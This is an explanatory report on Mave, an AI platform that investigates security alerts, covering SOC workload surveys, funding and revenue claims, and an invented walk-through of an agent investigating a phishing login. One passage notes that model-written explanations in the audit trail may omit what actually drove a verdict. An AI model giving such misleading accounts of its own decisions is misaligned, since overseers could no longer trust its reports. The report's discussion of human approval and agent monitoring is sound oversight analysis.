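# Mave and its AI platform for investigating security incidents

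## What did Mave announce, and what work does its product take over?

Mave is an Israeli cybersecurity company whose software uses artificial intelligence to investigate security alerts. On 22 October 2026 it came out of stealth, the period when a startup works without publicity, and announced $34 million in total funding. Orbach (2026), in *Cyber startup Mave raises $28 million Series A to automate threat investigations*, described a platform that follows up alerts across the security tools a company already owns, without requiring the company to centralise its data. The Jerusalem Post's *Cyber startup Mave steps out of the shadows with $34 million fundraising* reported the company's claim that the system "can investigate 100% of alerts within minutes". If the claim is true, the product's value depends on how people investigate alerts today and how much of that work they leave undone.

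### The team, the alerts and the software

The security operations centre (SOC) does this work. It is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The team spends most of its day on alerts, which are notices from security tools that something may be wrong. A large share of alerts turn out to come from harmless events, such as an administrator running an unusual script or a salesperson mistyping a password six times. A harmless event that a tool or a person judges to be an attack is called a false positive. An incident is a confirmed or strongly suspected attack, and it often triggers several alerts from different tools.

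Analysts first triage an alert, deciding whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. Investigating means gathering evidence to establish what happened, how it began and what it reached. Junior analysts usually handle triage, while the higher tiers of a SOC rely heavily on human judgment, according to *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this work.

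Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors laptops and servers and can isolate them from the network. A security information and event management system (SIEM) is a central store of logs, the records that computers keep of events. Analysts can search it, and it also raises alerts when activity departs from a baseline or matches a rule. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs fixed, pre-written response procedures called playbooks. Mave sells a newer kind of product built on AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out steps, such as database queries, towards a goal.

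### One alert, by hand

In an invented example, an accountant works in Leeds, but at ten past nine one morning their account logs in from Singapore for the first time. The alert contains a name, a time and a country. An analyst can't dismiss it, because break-ins through employees' accounts are common. Greene, an engineer at the training organisation SANS Institute, cites a 2026 survey in which 55% of organisations had suffered at least one identity-related compromise within twelve months.

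The analyst starts with the identity provider, the service that checks employees' passwords and admits them to the company's applications. Its sign-in log lists the network address, the browser, whether the company has registered the device, and whether the person passed a second check, such as a code on a phone. If the device is unknown, a correct password and a successful second check don't prove that the employee signed in. An attacker with a fake login page can pass the code along as the victim types it, or steal the token that keeps a browser signed in, and the log will still record a valid login. The sign-in's country is only an estimate from the network address. A VPN, which routes a person's traffic through another network, can make someone in Yorkshire appear to be in Singapore.

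The analyst checks the laptop next. Its EDR record lists the programs that ran and the connections they made, so the analyst can look for password-stealing malware and check whether somebody was using the laptop in Leeds at ten past nine. But EDR covers only the machines on which the company has installed it. That excludes the attacker's computer and, in most companies, the accountant's private phone, so a clean laptop doesn't answer the main question.

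The mailbox may contain the answer, such as a flight confirmation or a fake invoice with a link to a login page. The analyst also looks for new rules that forward or hide incoming mail, since intruders create these so the owner won't notice the intrusion. A lure that came by text message or phone call leaves no trace in the mailbox, and an intruder with access to the mailbox can delete the message that let them in.

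Finally, the analyst opens the cloud audit log, which lists what the account did in the company's cloud services, such as changing permissions, creating access keys and downloading files. The analyst uses it to work out the blast radius, meaning the accounts, machines and data that the incident has reached or could reach. Some services log changes by default but log the reading of individual files only if the customer has turned that on. Every entry shows which account was used, but that doesn't establish who was using it.

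The analyst then decides whether the alert is a real incident. A fake invoice from the previous afternoon, a laptop in use in Leeds and two hundred downloads from a finance folder together leave little doubt, so the analyst declares an incident and begins containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. The analyst ends the account's sessions, resets the password and perhaps disables the account for the day. If there is a flight confirmation and no odd downloads, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive. If the evidence is inconclusive, the analyst phones the accountant.

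Two features of this routine matter for anything a vendor might automate. First, each finding determines the next search, so a fake invoice in one mailbox sends the analyst to look for other people who received it. Jajodia and colleagues similarly observe that investigations in general follow several paths at once rather than a straight line. Second, differences between systems create clerical work. Four systems mean four screens, often with different query languages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one log labeling an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". Analysts also have to align logs from different time zones before they can put the events in order.

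### Why the work piles up

Vendors paid for most of the recent surveys of SOC workloads, and they sell remedies for the problem the surveys measure. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, surveyed IT and security staff across North America for Crogl, an AI vendor, and CIO Dive reported the results. ViB ran a survey for Prophet Security, which also sells AI to SOCs, and Prophet's marketing director summarised it in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). The analyst firm Omdia ran another for Microsoft, which uses it in *Unify now or pay later* (2026) to argue for unified security platforms, which it sells. Vectra AI, which makes threat-detection software, released its own survey, and TechIntelPro reported the figures in *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026).

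| Survey and sponsor | Reported by | Respondents | Alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl | CIO Dive | 649 | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI | TechIntelPro | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | 63% ("unaddressed") |
| Omdia for Microsoft | Microsoft | 300 | not given | 42% |
| ViB for Prophet Security | Kohgadai | 250 | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% on average |

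SANS Institute's 2025 survey produced figures in the same range, with nearly half of all alerts going uninvestigated and two-thirds of teams unable to keep pace. SANS earns its income from training, though vendors sponsor some of its publications.

The daily counts differ much more than the shares. This may be because a few very large organisations raise the averages; in Prophet's survey, they pull the mean to about ten times the median. The Ponemon and Vectra figures are also averages, so a typical company probably receives far fewer alerts a day than the thousands reported in headlines.

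"Investigated" is also ambiguous. Seven people handle the 4,330 daily alerts in the Ponemon survey, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). If they work eight hours each and get through 37% of the alerts, each investigated alert gets about two minutes. That is too little time to check an identity provider, a laptop, a mailbox and an audit log, so respondents must have counted quick looks or work that software did for them. Prophet's respondents put a thorough investigation at about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. At 45 minutes each, even 100 alerts a day would take 75 hours, or full shifts for more than nine analysts, and 35% of the SOCs in that survey have fewer than ten. Many alerts don't need a thorough investigation, and small teams presumably receive fewer alerts, but even a fairly ordinary company would still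 have too few analysts.

It is less clear that the backlog is growing. Vectra's average fell from 3,832 alerts a day to 2,992 in a year, although Techzine notes that teams still spend 2.5 hours a day on triage. In Prophet's surveys, the share of alerts going uninvestigated fell from 40% in 2025 (Kohgadai, 2025, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*) to 28% in 2026, but the two surveys questioned different people, so the drop may be partly due to the change in sample.

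Skipping an alert is risky, though often harmless. Omdia's respondents estimated that only 46% of alerts were false positives, and 60% of Prophet's reported that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data, running systems or the business at risk. Forty per cent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to follow up its alerts. Delay is also harmful. In the Prophet survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up. Kohgadai compares this with an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders need 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they enter to another.

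The number of tools slows each investigation further, though estimates of that number also vary by source. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 162 large enterprises and found an average of 45 cybersecurity tools. IBM's research institute and Palo Alto Networks found 83 tools from about 29 vendors, but both IBM and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Deloitte's *How CFOs can turn cybersecurity spend into measurable risk reduction* repeats their figure. The number of screens matters more to an analyst investigating an alert than the number of licences. Omdia's respondents moved between 10.9 consoles on average, and only about 59% of their tools sent data to the SIEM, so the central store meant to spare analysts this switching lacks records from about two in five tools. Two-thirds of the SOCs lost a fifth of their week to collecting and matching data. Leaders seem more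 concerned about this than about the shortage of staff. In a SANS Institute (2026) survey, 24% named the lack of visibility across the enterprise as their biggest barrier, ranking it above staffing.

### What fixed procedures could not do

SOAR software was supposed to take over this drudgery, and it does take over some of it. A playbook for the unfamiliar login might end the session, disable the account and open a ticket if the country is new and the employee is not on the travel list. This takes seconds in the case its author had in mind. But if the accountant checks her email from a hotel while on holiday abroad, the playbook locks her out. An attacker who rents a server in Leeds never triggers it. It also doesn't protect a colleague on the travel list who types a password into a fake page at the airport. Someone can write another branch for each of these cases, but they then have to test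 the branches, repair them whenever a tool changes its output, and do the same for every other type of alert.

According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, a SOAR platform needs security professionals to choose what to automate, engineers to design the automation, developers to judge its effect on in-house software, and lawyers or compliance experts to assess the consequences. A badly configured platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident and disrupt services by isolating the affected systems. An expensive platform may also go unused if staff lack the confidence or expertise to maintain it. The guidance advises against buying SOAR without an established SIEM or an experienced security team, which rules out many of the teams that most need the help.

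In their research, Jajodia and colleagues similarly conclude that SOAR gives partial automation and still demands substantial customisation and manual effort. The chief executive of Mate, which competes with Mave and has a commercial interest in the argument, told CTech that maintaining endless playbooks does not scale. A figure from Splunk is perhaps more telling, because the company sells both SIEM and SOAR software. In its *State of Security 2025*, 46% of respondents spent more time maintaining their tools than defending the organisation.

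### What changes when software picks the next query

An agent doesn't need anyone to write out the path in advance. It receives the login alert, access to the company's systems and a goal, which is to find out whether this was an attack. It runs a query and chooses the next one based on the result. If the mailbox search turns up a fake invoice, the agent can then search for other recipients. According to the CybersecTools product directory entry *Mave SecOps Operating System Platform*, Mave's product draws on identity, endpoint, email and cloud records, the same four kinds the analyst worked through above.

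An agent is less predictable than a playbook, which takes the same path every time. Some vendors try to combine the two approaches. According to SiliconANGLE, Mate lets customers convert their playbooks into what it calls investigative intent, so that the customer still shapes the investigation while the AI reasons through it.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a small system of this kind and measured how much the queries contribute. They deliberately kept the alert vague, using only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and identifying a web server. The language model also received a summary of the network log, with event counts, the most common alert types and the busiest addresses. It then chose up to four queries from a predefined list, could write one database query of its own, and picked keywords for searching the remaining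 text logs. A second call to the model summarised the results. A third either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sent the case through the process once more. The researchers ran each of four language models 100 times on logs from a real attack exercise and 100 times on logs from a quiet period.

Given only the alert and the summary, no model called the attack malicious in any run. When they could also use the queries, the models did so in 81% to 100% of runs. The zero is only weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the decisive evidence (286 failed logins on a single user's account) was in logs the models had not yet searched, and a careful analyst would also have withheld judgment. The result shows that even small, cheap models, well behind the best of late 2026, can find such evidence when they have a short menu of queries and a narrow time window. It comes from a single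 attack scenario, and the researchers say their system is not a proper AI agent because so many of its steps are set in advance.

The quiet logs are closer to what fills a SOC's queue, and results on them were less consistent. Only two of 400 runs raised a false alarm, but the share that correctly ended in "benign" ranged from 89% for Claude 3 Haiku to zero for GPT-5-mini, which had caught the attack every time. GPT-5-mini marked all 100 harmless cases "uncertain", so an analyst would have had to open every one.

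## Who is behind Mave, and what do its funding and sales figures show?

Investors have put $34 million into Mave over two rounds, expecting large companies to pay for agents to do this work. In a seed round, investors buy shares in a company that may have little more than a team and an early product. A Series A usually follows once the company has some customers and wants to expand. According to Orbach, Dell Technologies Capital and Emerge Ventures led the $6 million seed round. Red Dot Capital Partners led the $28 million Series A, and Lumir Growth Partners also took part.

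Some coverage combines the seed round and the Series A. The Jerusalem Post opened its article with a single round of about $34 million before separating the Series A from the seed investors, and Walla's headline, *סטארטאפ הסייבר Mave יוצא מהצללים עם גיוס של 34 מיליון דולר* (2026), also presents the total as one raise. The total is correct, but $6 million of it was an earlier, riskier investment with different lead investors.

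### The investors and the plan for the money

Red Dot is an Israeli venture capital fund, and Lumir is an Israeli-Australian one. Emerge is a small early-stage fund that invests mainly in Israel. F4 Fund, which profiles venture investors, names two partners at Emerge and lists Mave in Emerge's portfolio.

Dell Technologies Capital is the venture arm of the computer maker Dell. It says on its website that it seeks financial returns and takes board seats. It also offers its startups help with pricing, sales coaching and introductions to customers, and claims access to more than 98% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. For a startup with a few dozen employees, those introductions could be as valuable as the cash. They also make early sales harder to interpret, because a large company may be more willing to try a product when an investor it knows makes the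 introduction. Mave hasn't disclosed how it met its customers.

Orbach reports that Mave will spend the new money on AI research, its products for large companies and international expansion. The Jerusalem Post adds that Mave employs just over 30 people, most of them in Israel, and plans to double the team. Assuming each employee costs $200,000 a year, a staff of 60 would cost $12 million a year, which the Series A alone would cover for about 28 months. This estimate leaves out revenue and the cost of running the AI models.

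Mave was partly public during its stealth period. In May 2026, Startupim's *MAVE Security · raw details*, a startup directory entry that Mave had claimed, already described the AI agents and linked to the company's website. It gave no amount raised and listed the company's stage as "Pre-Funding". Mave could therefore show its product to buyers for months while keeping its finances and investors out of the news.

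### The founders

Raziel Oren, Mave's chief executive, and Guy Eshel, its chief technology officer, are former officers of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. That background is common among Israeli founders. CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech funding rounds in 2026* (2026) reports that a former commander of the unit co-founded the data security company Sentra, and that former researchers from the unit started Enigma, which builds AI models for robots.

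Their later jobs are more closely related to Mave's work. Oren ran marketing and go-to-market work (finding and winning customers) at Wing Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company. Wing's founders had headed the Israeli military's cyber division and its cyber operations department, according to The Jerusalem Post. Eshel came from Alterya, another Israeli startup. Chainalysis, an American company that analyses blockchain transactions, bought Alterya for about $150 million in January 2025, while Alterya was still operating out of public view.

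Reports differ on what Eshel did there. The Jerusalem Post calls him "a founder and the first employee", while Orbach says he joined as the first employee and later became vice president of research and development. Orbach's version is more plausible because people don't usually call a founder an employee, and it names a specific later job. Either way, Eshel has senior engineering experience at a startup that sold for $150 million, but founding it would be a stronger credential than joining early.

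### How old and how large is the company?

The Jerusalem Post and פרוסנר (2026), in the Hebrew trade press article *מייב סקיוריטי גייסה 34 מיליון דולר ותכפיל את כוח האדם*, both report that Mave raised the money within about a year of its founding. But the Israeli companies register, as reproduced in Startupim's *MAVE Security*, lists the incorporation date as 26 January 2025, almost 21 months before the launch.

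Both dates could be right. A company in stealth can close a round and announce it much later, so Mave may have had the money by early 2026. The register also records a new director in March 2026, which would fit an investor taking a board seat, although companies add directors for other reasons. If the Series A closed that early, most of the sales growth Mave now advertises came after its investors had committed, so it can't have been their reason for investing. The founders may also be counting from the day they began full-time work.

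The register also lists a charge, which is a lender's legal claim on a company's assets. Mave registered it in February 2026, and it is still active. It could secure a substantial loan on top of the $34 million or something as minor as a bank guarantee for an office lease.

The headcounts are harder to reconcile. Startupim, a directory, counted 14 employees in September 2026, and The Jerusalem Post reported 30 a month later. Mave is unlikely to have hired 16 people in a few weeks, so one of the counts is probably wrong. Startupim's looks weaker because it rests on a single data point, and the directory has marked the profile as under review for possible errors. The profile also lists Mave as "Pre-Funding" while showing that it has raised $34 million. But the larger count comes from coverage of Mave's launch, and a company has reasons to count generously, for instance by including contractors.

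### What 400% growth could mean

The Jerusalem Post reports that Mave's "annual recurring revenue run rate" grew by about 400% in half a year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's current subscription contracts. A run rate is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The two can differ considerably for a young company, and Mave hasn't explained how it combines them.

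Growth of 400% means that the company added four times its starting revenue and ended with five times as much. A company that grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million would qualify, and it would need only two new customers paying $1 million a year each. The effort behind the same percentage depends on the starting point:

| ARR at the start | ARR six months later | New contracts needed at $1 million a year | New contracts needed at $1 million over three years |
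|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | $1.25 million | 1 | 3 |
| $0.5 million | $2.5 million | 2 | 6 |
| $1 million | $5 million | 4 | 12 |
| $2.5 million | $12.5 million | 10 | 30 |

The last column matters because Mave describes its deals as "worth $1 million and above" without saying how long the contracts last. A three-year contract worth $1 million in total adds about $333,000 to annual recurring revenue (ARR).

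A pilot, or paid trial, can distort the figure further. If one of the two new customers in the $0.5 million example had bought a three-month pilot for $250,000, the pilot would count as $1 million a year, and the run rate would still reach $2.5 million. If that customer then left, the run rate would fall to $1.5 million, which is 200% above the original base, and Mave would have received only $250,000 of the $1 million it counted. A strict definition of ARR would exclude the pilot, because nothing obliges the customer to pay again. Mave may well use the strict definition, but outsiders can't check.

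The growth and deal claims together give a rough idea of Mave's possible size, assuming it has signed just two deals of exactly $1 million and lost no customers. If both are one-year contracts from the past half-year, they added $2 million to ARR, which is now at least $2.5 million. If both run for three years, the minimum falls to about $830,000. If Mave instead signed two one-year contracts before the half-year began, it started from at least $2 million and has now passed $10 million, which would be remarkable for a company less than two years old. The Jerusalem Post's wording, that Mave "is already signing" such deals, fits the smaller figures better. More or larger deals would raise all these estimates.

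Some other Israeli startups have given enough information that their revenue doesn't have to be guessed. CTech's list includes an AI sales platform, run by Stav Levi-Neumark, that reached a run rate of $15 million after growing by 800%, which implies a starting point of about $1.7 million. MIND, which sells software to stop data leaks, reached $10 million within 18 months of its first sales. But companies also commonly report growth without a starting figure. On the same list, Daylight, a security company that combines AI agents with human experts, reports that its revenue has grown more than 40-fold in a year, and a startup that secures AI agents reported in October that its revenue had grown eightfold since January. Mave's percentage is therefore unexceptional for a young company, since almost any early sale produces a large percentage increase. Keeping up the pace would be much harder,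 because another fivefold rise in six months, from $2.5 million, would take ten more contracts at $1 million a year.

### The Fortune 50 deals

Mave lists three kinds of customer for its large deals: Fortune 50 companies (the top fifty in the Fortune 500), global security service providers and financial institutions. Companies as large as the Fortune 50 usually review a supplier's security and finances at length, particularly when its software will have access to their security systems. Passing several such reviews would be an achievement for a startup of about 30 people.

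It wouldn't establish that these companies have handed their alerts over to Mave. The Jerusalem Post cites a survey by the website Security Budget in which organisations spent an average of 0.69% of revenue on cybersecurity. At that rate, a company with $100 billion in revenue, roughly the size of the smaller Fortune 50 members, would spend $690 million a year, and a $1 million contract would be about 0.15% of that. The largest companies may spend a smaller share of revenue, but even at a third of the rate, the contract would be less than half a percent of the security budget. One division could spend that much on an experiment while the main SOC carried on as before.

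Security service providers monitor many clients at once, so a contract with one provider could bring Mave's agents into dozens of organisations. But the contract's value may depend on how many clients the provider eventually signs up. If Mave counts the full potential value, the headline figure could be well above what the provider has committed to pay.

The launch coverage also leaves unclear whether all three kinds of customer have signed million-dollar deals and how many Fortune 50 companies are involved, though the plural implies at least two.

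### What Mave has not disclosed

Mave has not named any customers or published its annual recurring revenue (ARR) or valuation. The valuation can't be calculated from the funding total alone, because it also depends on the share of the company that investors received. If $28 million bought a fifth of Mave, the company would be worth $140 million, including the new cash, compared with $280 million if it bought a tenth.

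Little has come out since the October launch to fill these gaps. CTech's list, which runs to 11 November, has no news of Mave after the funding announcement. Dell Technologies Capital's home page features a post titled "Mave: Building the Agentic SecOps System for Modern Enterprise", but the firm is a shareholder and gains if Mave sells well. A named customer's account of what the agents do in its SOC, and what it pays for them, would be much better evidence.

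Renewals would be better still, and Mave can't have many yet. If revenue grew fivefold in six months, at least 80% of current revenue comes from business won in that period. One-year contracts signed in the six months before the launch come up for renewal between April and October 2027.

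## How does Mave's platform investigate an incident?

Mave's account of how its agents handle ordinary alerts is consistent but short. The Jerusalem Post reported the company's description at the launch, and the directories CybersecTools and Startupim carry longer versions. Mave has claimed its Startupim profile, so the company probably wrote the description there. None of these descriptions comes from anyone who has tested the product independently.

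### From connection to verdict

A customer first connects Mave to its existing tools through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Both directories call these connections "scoped", which normally means that the customer issues a credential that permits only certain requests. For example, a credential for the identity provider might let Mave read the sign-in log but not reset a password. Besides the four kinds of system in the manual investigation, CybersecTools lists connections to the audit trails of online applications, data platforms and IT workflows.

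The logs stay where they are. When an alert arrives, the platform asks each tool for the relevant records in a form that the tool accepts. These three queries, in invented syntax, all concern the accountant in Leeds:

```
Identity provider   user = "jhartley" AND event = "sign_in" AND time > 08:00Z
Laptop (EDR)        SELECT program, started FROM processes WHERE host = "LDS-FIN-07"
Mailbox             to:jane.hartley received:yesterday has:link
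```

The identity provider lists the accountant under a username, the EDR software under her laptop's name and the mail system under an email address. The platform has to establish that all three belong to the same person before it can combine the records into one timeline. It also has to convert the timestamps to the same time zone. In summer, a login that the identity provider records at 08:10 universal time happened at 09:10 in Leeds. If the laptop's log uses local time and the platform fails to convert it, an accountant who sat down at 08:52 will seem to have been away from her desk during the login.

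Mave hasn't explained how it solves this. CrowdStrike, a larger rival, has published an outline of its own approach. *The Architecture of Agentic Defense* describes a shared data model that maps each tool's labels to common definitions, and a query engine that works out which stores hold the answer. The engine then translates the query for each store or passes it through unchanged. Mave could have built a similar translator, or it could have a language model write each query from scratch. A fixed translator is easier to test, while a model could cope with an unfamiliar tool. But the model might also write a query that runs without an error and searches the wrong hour, returning the same empty list as if nothing had happened.

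The platform uses the joined findings to produce a timeline, an estimate of the blast radius and a verdict on the root cause, meaning the event that let the attacker in. It sends the results back to the customer's SIEM and case management software, according to Startupim. Startupim also claims in the same profile that Mave "replaces fragmented SIEM and SOAR workflows". Both can be true if Mave replaces analysts' work around the SIEM while the customer keeps the SIEM itself.

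According to CybersecTools, Mave's platform has three components. Mave Brain investigates incidents, Mave Warden continuously searches for threats that haven't raised an alert, and Mave Controller carries out the response. Analysts can also query the connected systems in ordinary language, such as "Who else received this invoice?", and get an answer with supporting evidence.

### The Leeds login again

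The following investigation illustrates how an agent could handle the unfamiliar login. It isn't a record of Mave's software, and every name, time and result is invented. All times are Leeds time. The alert arrives at 09:11, a minute after the accountant's account signs in from Singapore.

| Query | What comes back | What the agent asks next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity provider: this account's sign-ins over 30 days | 62 sign-ins from Leeds on the company laptop, then one from Singapore on an unregistered device, with the second check passed | Was she using her own laptop at the time? |
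| 2. EDR: activity on her laptop since 08:30 | Unlocked at 08:52, spreadsheet open, connected to the office network, no malware | How could someone else have obtained her password and code? |
| 3. Email: messages with outside links over three days, plus new mail rules | An invoice at 16:40 yesterday from an address resembling a supplier's, with a link to a login page; no new rules | Who else received it? |
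| 4. Email: all recipients of that link | Five employees | Did any of the others sign in from somewhere unusual? |
| 5. Identity provider: sign-ins by those five since 16:40 | A buyer's account signed in from the same Singapore network at 08:57 | What have the two accounts done since? |
| 6. Cloud audit log: both accounts since 08:57 | 200 downloads from a finance folder by the accountant's account, starting at 09:12; nothing yet from the buyer's | Enough for a verdict |

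The buyer's login raised no alert because she travels often and the company's detection rule exempts her. The agent connects her to the incident only through its fourth and fifth queries, which it has no reason to run until it has found the invoice. The finished timeline begins at 16:40 the previous day, more than sixteen hours before the alert. The root cause is the fake login page, and the blast radius now includes a second account.

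The agent's next steps would have been different if the queries had returned different results. If the first query had shown the Singapore login coming from her registered laptop, the agent might have checked whether the network address belonged to a VPN service. It could then have looked for signs of normal activity on the laptop and closed the alert after three queries. If the laptop had been switched off, the second query would have returned very little, and the agent would have needed to determine whether the laptop was off or the request had failed.

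The order also affects what the agent can find. An agent that began with the cloud audit log at 09:11 would have found no downloads, because they hadn't started. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mave's platform keeps collecting new information during an investigation, which would help here if it includes repeating earlier queries. It would help less where a cloud service takes half an hour to write events to its log, because an investigation that ends within minutes would still miss the downloads.

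The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. The third query already makes an attack very likely, but an agent that stopped there would have given the correct verdict on the accountant and left the intruder in the buyer's account. SiliconANGLE's *Gravwell adds five AI agents that gather their own investigation context* (2026) describes agents from Gravwell, a security data company, that run queries and collect evidence until they have something worth an analyst's time. A harmless alert may never produce such evidence, so these agents presumably also need a limit on time or the number of queries. Eilertsen and colleagues capped the number of queries in their experiment. Mave hasn't published its stopping rule.

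Estimating the blast radius also takes more than logs. The audit log lists what the two accounts have opened so far, but the accounts' permissions determine what the intruder could still open, which may include the payment system as well as the finance folder. CybersecTools mentions a blast radius assessment but doesn't specify whether it covers both past and potential access.

### Searching without an alert

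Threat hunting means looking for intruders who haven't triggered any alert. A hunter starts with a guess about how an attacker might behave and searches for traces of that behavior. The guess often comes from threat intelligence, which is information about the groups now attacking companies and their methods. Suppose a report describes criminals who steal a password with a fake invoice and register their own phone for the second login check so they can return later. A hunter would list every phone registered to an employee's account in the past month and look for those added soon after a sign-in from an unknown device.

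People do this work when they have time, and a team that can't keep up with its alerts has little time for it. According to CybersecTools, Warden does it continuously, prioritizes active campaigns, and adapts as attackers' tactics and the customer's systems change. In the Leeds example, a hunt for several employees signing in from the same foreign network could have connected the buyer's account with the accountant's as soon as the second login appeared.

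A hunt can only find traces that some tool has recorded. Startupim's profile says the platform also runs automated coverage tests to highlight blind spots, but doesn't explain how they work. A test could go through a catalogue of attackers' techniques and check whether any connected tool would log each one. This would reveal, for example, that the company had never turned on logging for reads of individual files. A test could also simulate an attack harmlessly and check whether an alert follows. This is stricter, because a tool can log an event without having a rule that reacts to it.

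Hunts also produce many harmless leads. Somebody has to investigate each newly registered phone, though most will belong to employees who have just bought one. Mave advertises verdicts "instead of more alerts", so Warden presumably passes its leads to Brain and shows analysts only the cases that Brain doesn't dismiss as harmless. Neither directory describes this handover.

### How the tuning loop works

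According to CybersecTools, the platform identifies recurring false positives, proposes a better detection rule, validates the rule's impact and sends the change through "approval gates". SiliconANGLE reports a similar feature at Mate, which uses the results of its investigations to tune noisy detections.

Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever an employee signs in from a new country. Over three months it raises 120 alerts, and the agents judge 117 of them harmless, mostly sign-ins by salespeople in hotels. The platform proposes skipping the alert when the person is using a registered company laptop. It tests the new rule on the same three months of data. The new rule would have raised nine alerts, including those for all three real attacks. A detection engineer reviews and approves the proposal.

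The figure of 117 is the weak point because it could include a real attack that the agents wrongly closed as harmless. The loop would count that attack as a false positive, and the test would then count silencing it in the new rule's favor. Each such mistake makes the next one harder to notice, because similar attacks no longer raise an alert. Past data also can't show how the rule would perform against a method no attacker has tried on this company, such as using malware on the registered laptop itself.

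The human approval therefore matters a good deal, as does what the approver can see. An engineer who sees only the totals will probably approve the change, while one who can open a sample of the 117 closed cases has some chance of finding the error. Mave hasn't published what the proposal contains, who has to approve it, or whether customers can let some changes through automatically. Even so, a reviewed change is safer than the common alternative of turning off a noisy rule.

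### Acting on the verdict

Controller's listed actions are contain, disable, revoke and quarantine. In the Leeds case, it could revoke both stolen sessions, disable the two accounts until their owners have new passwords, and quarantine the fake invoice in all five mailboxes. It should leave the accountant's laptop alone, since the intruder never accessed it. According to Startupim, analysts can also start remediation playbooks from the same interface, update tickets and document the incident.

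The Jerusalem Post reports that the platform acts within permissions and rules that the customer sets. A cautious company might let it end a session but require an analyst's approval before it disables an account, because a wrong verdict would lock out an employee or stop a service. CybersecTools calls the response "closed-loop" without defining the term. In engineering, the term usually means that a system checks the result of its action and corrects it if necessary. In this example, Controller would query the identity provider again to confirm that the Singapore session had ended.

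Response also requires broader "scoped" access than investigation does. Brain and Warden only need to read records, but Controller needs credentials that can disable accounts and isolate machines. A customer that only wants investigations could withhold those credentials and keep the platform read-only if Mave sells or configures the components separately. Mave doesn't say in its public descriptions whether it does.

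Mave also promises a record of every query, decision and action, so that the security team can trace the information behind each verdict. The queries and their results are the most useful part, because an analyst can rerun the queries. A language model writes the explanation of each decision and may leave out what actually led to the verdict. Customers can partly check the record against the connected tools, many of which keep their own logs of API requests. Some vendors also sell separate monitoring for AI agents. Baez, in *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, describes how Splunk can track who used an agent, what it accessed and whether its behaviour seems normal.

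### "100% of alerts within minutes"

The speed in Mave's headline claim is believable. If each of the six queries in the Leeds example took 30 seconds, including the time the model needed to choose it, the agent would reach a verdict in three minutes. Large searches and slow tools would add time, but software avoids nearly all the waiting and screen-switching that slow an analyst down.

"100%" is harder to interpret. Mave's statement describes what the system *can* do, and gives no customer's actual results. It can only cover alerts that reach the platform, which excludes alerts from tools the customer hasn't connected. Mave also hasn't defined an investigation. Six queries across four systems would clearly count, but a single query followed by "probably harmless" might count too, and would require much less work to run on every alert. "Within minutes" could be measured from when the tool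 raises the alert or from when an agent picks it up, which may be much later during a burst of alerts.

### The technical facts Mave hasn't published

Mave hasn't named the AI models it uses. The Jerusalem Post reports only that Mave adapts them for handling many tasks quickly and for complex analysis. This might mean a cheaper model for sorting most alerts and a stronger one for difficult cases, or a single model for both. Customers would also want to know who runs the models, because if Mave sends evidence to an outside AI company, that company receives parts of their logs and emails.

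The company hasn't explained how the software resolves conflicting evidence either. For example, the accountant's mailbox might have contained a confirmation for a flight that landed in Singapore that morning, even though somebody was using her laptop in Leeds. She may have flown out and lent the laptop to a colleague, or cancelled the trip. Or an intruder may have read about the trip in her email and chosen a server in Singapore to match. An agent could trust the laptop evidence over the booking, hand the case to an analyst, or message her through a channel the intruder doesn't control. Each choice is defensible, but a buyer can't tell which one Mave's agents would make or whether they would choose consistently.

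Mave's platform works "without ingesting your data" in the sense that it doesn't copy whole logs into a new database, but its agents have to receive the results of their queries to reason about them. The promised audit trail must also keep some of those results so that the security team can see what a decision was based on six months later, when the original log may have expired. In the Leeds case, the stored results could include the text of the invoice, two employees' sign-in histories and the names of 200 financial files. Mave hasn't published what it keeps, where or for how long, and the benefits of leaving the rest of the data in place depend partly on those details.

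Mave has given no rate of correct verdicts, missed attacks or false alarms, which is the most important gap in what it has disclosed. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has reported that after a redesign of its own AI triage, the share of AI verdicts that matched the analyst's reason for closing the case rose from 60% to 92%. That figure may overstate accuracy, because the analysts now start by checking the AI's summary, and a busy analyst may simply agree with it. A better test would have analysts investigate a random sample of alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts, then compare their conclusions with the AI's.

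## What is gained and lost by leaving security data where it is?

In the long-running debate over where to keep security logs, Mave favours federated querying, which searches them where they already are. For about twenty years, most companies have copied their logs into a central store, either a SIEM or a data lake, which holds large volumes of raw records more cheaply. The practitioner Ray argues in *The SIEM Isn't Dying. Its Job Is Splitting in Two* that companies did this because query engines needed all the data in one place and one format. Agents that can query each tool in its own language weaken that reason. But a central store can also keep records after the original tool has deleted them, when a live query could no longer retrieve them.

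### One question, asked two ways

Suppose the analyst in the Leeds case wants to see other activity on the accountant's account from the past 90 days, in case the intruder had used it before.

With a central SIEM, most of the work happens before the analyst asks a question. Every connected tool sends its logs there. For each type of log, a small program called a parser sorts the username, network address and time into common fields. The analyst then runs one query and gets a single list in time order. Microsoft includes 90 days of storage in the price of its SIEM, Sentinel, which is just long enough for this question. The list leaves out events from any tool the company never connected and any detail the parsers dropped.

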